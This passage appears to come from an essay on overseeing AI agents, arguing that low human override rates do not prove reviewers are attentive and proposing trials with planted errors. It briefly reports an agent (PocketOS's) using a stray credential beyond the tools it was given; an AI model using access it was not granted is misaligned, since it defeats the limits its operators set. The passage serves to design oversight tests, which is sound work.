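*AGENTSAFE* recommends tracking how often people override an agent. But a low override rate, like the high approval rate in Claude Code, does not show whether reviewers are paying attention. A trial with planted errors can show this, as long as reviewers do not know which requests are tests.

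Failures that nobody thought to list are the hardest to test for. PocketOS's agent used a stray token, so testing only the tools Crane had deliberately given it would have missed that route. Before testing routes, a buyer should search everything the agent can read for working credentials and try each one against a test copy of the service.
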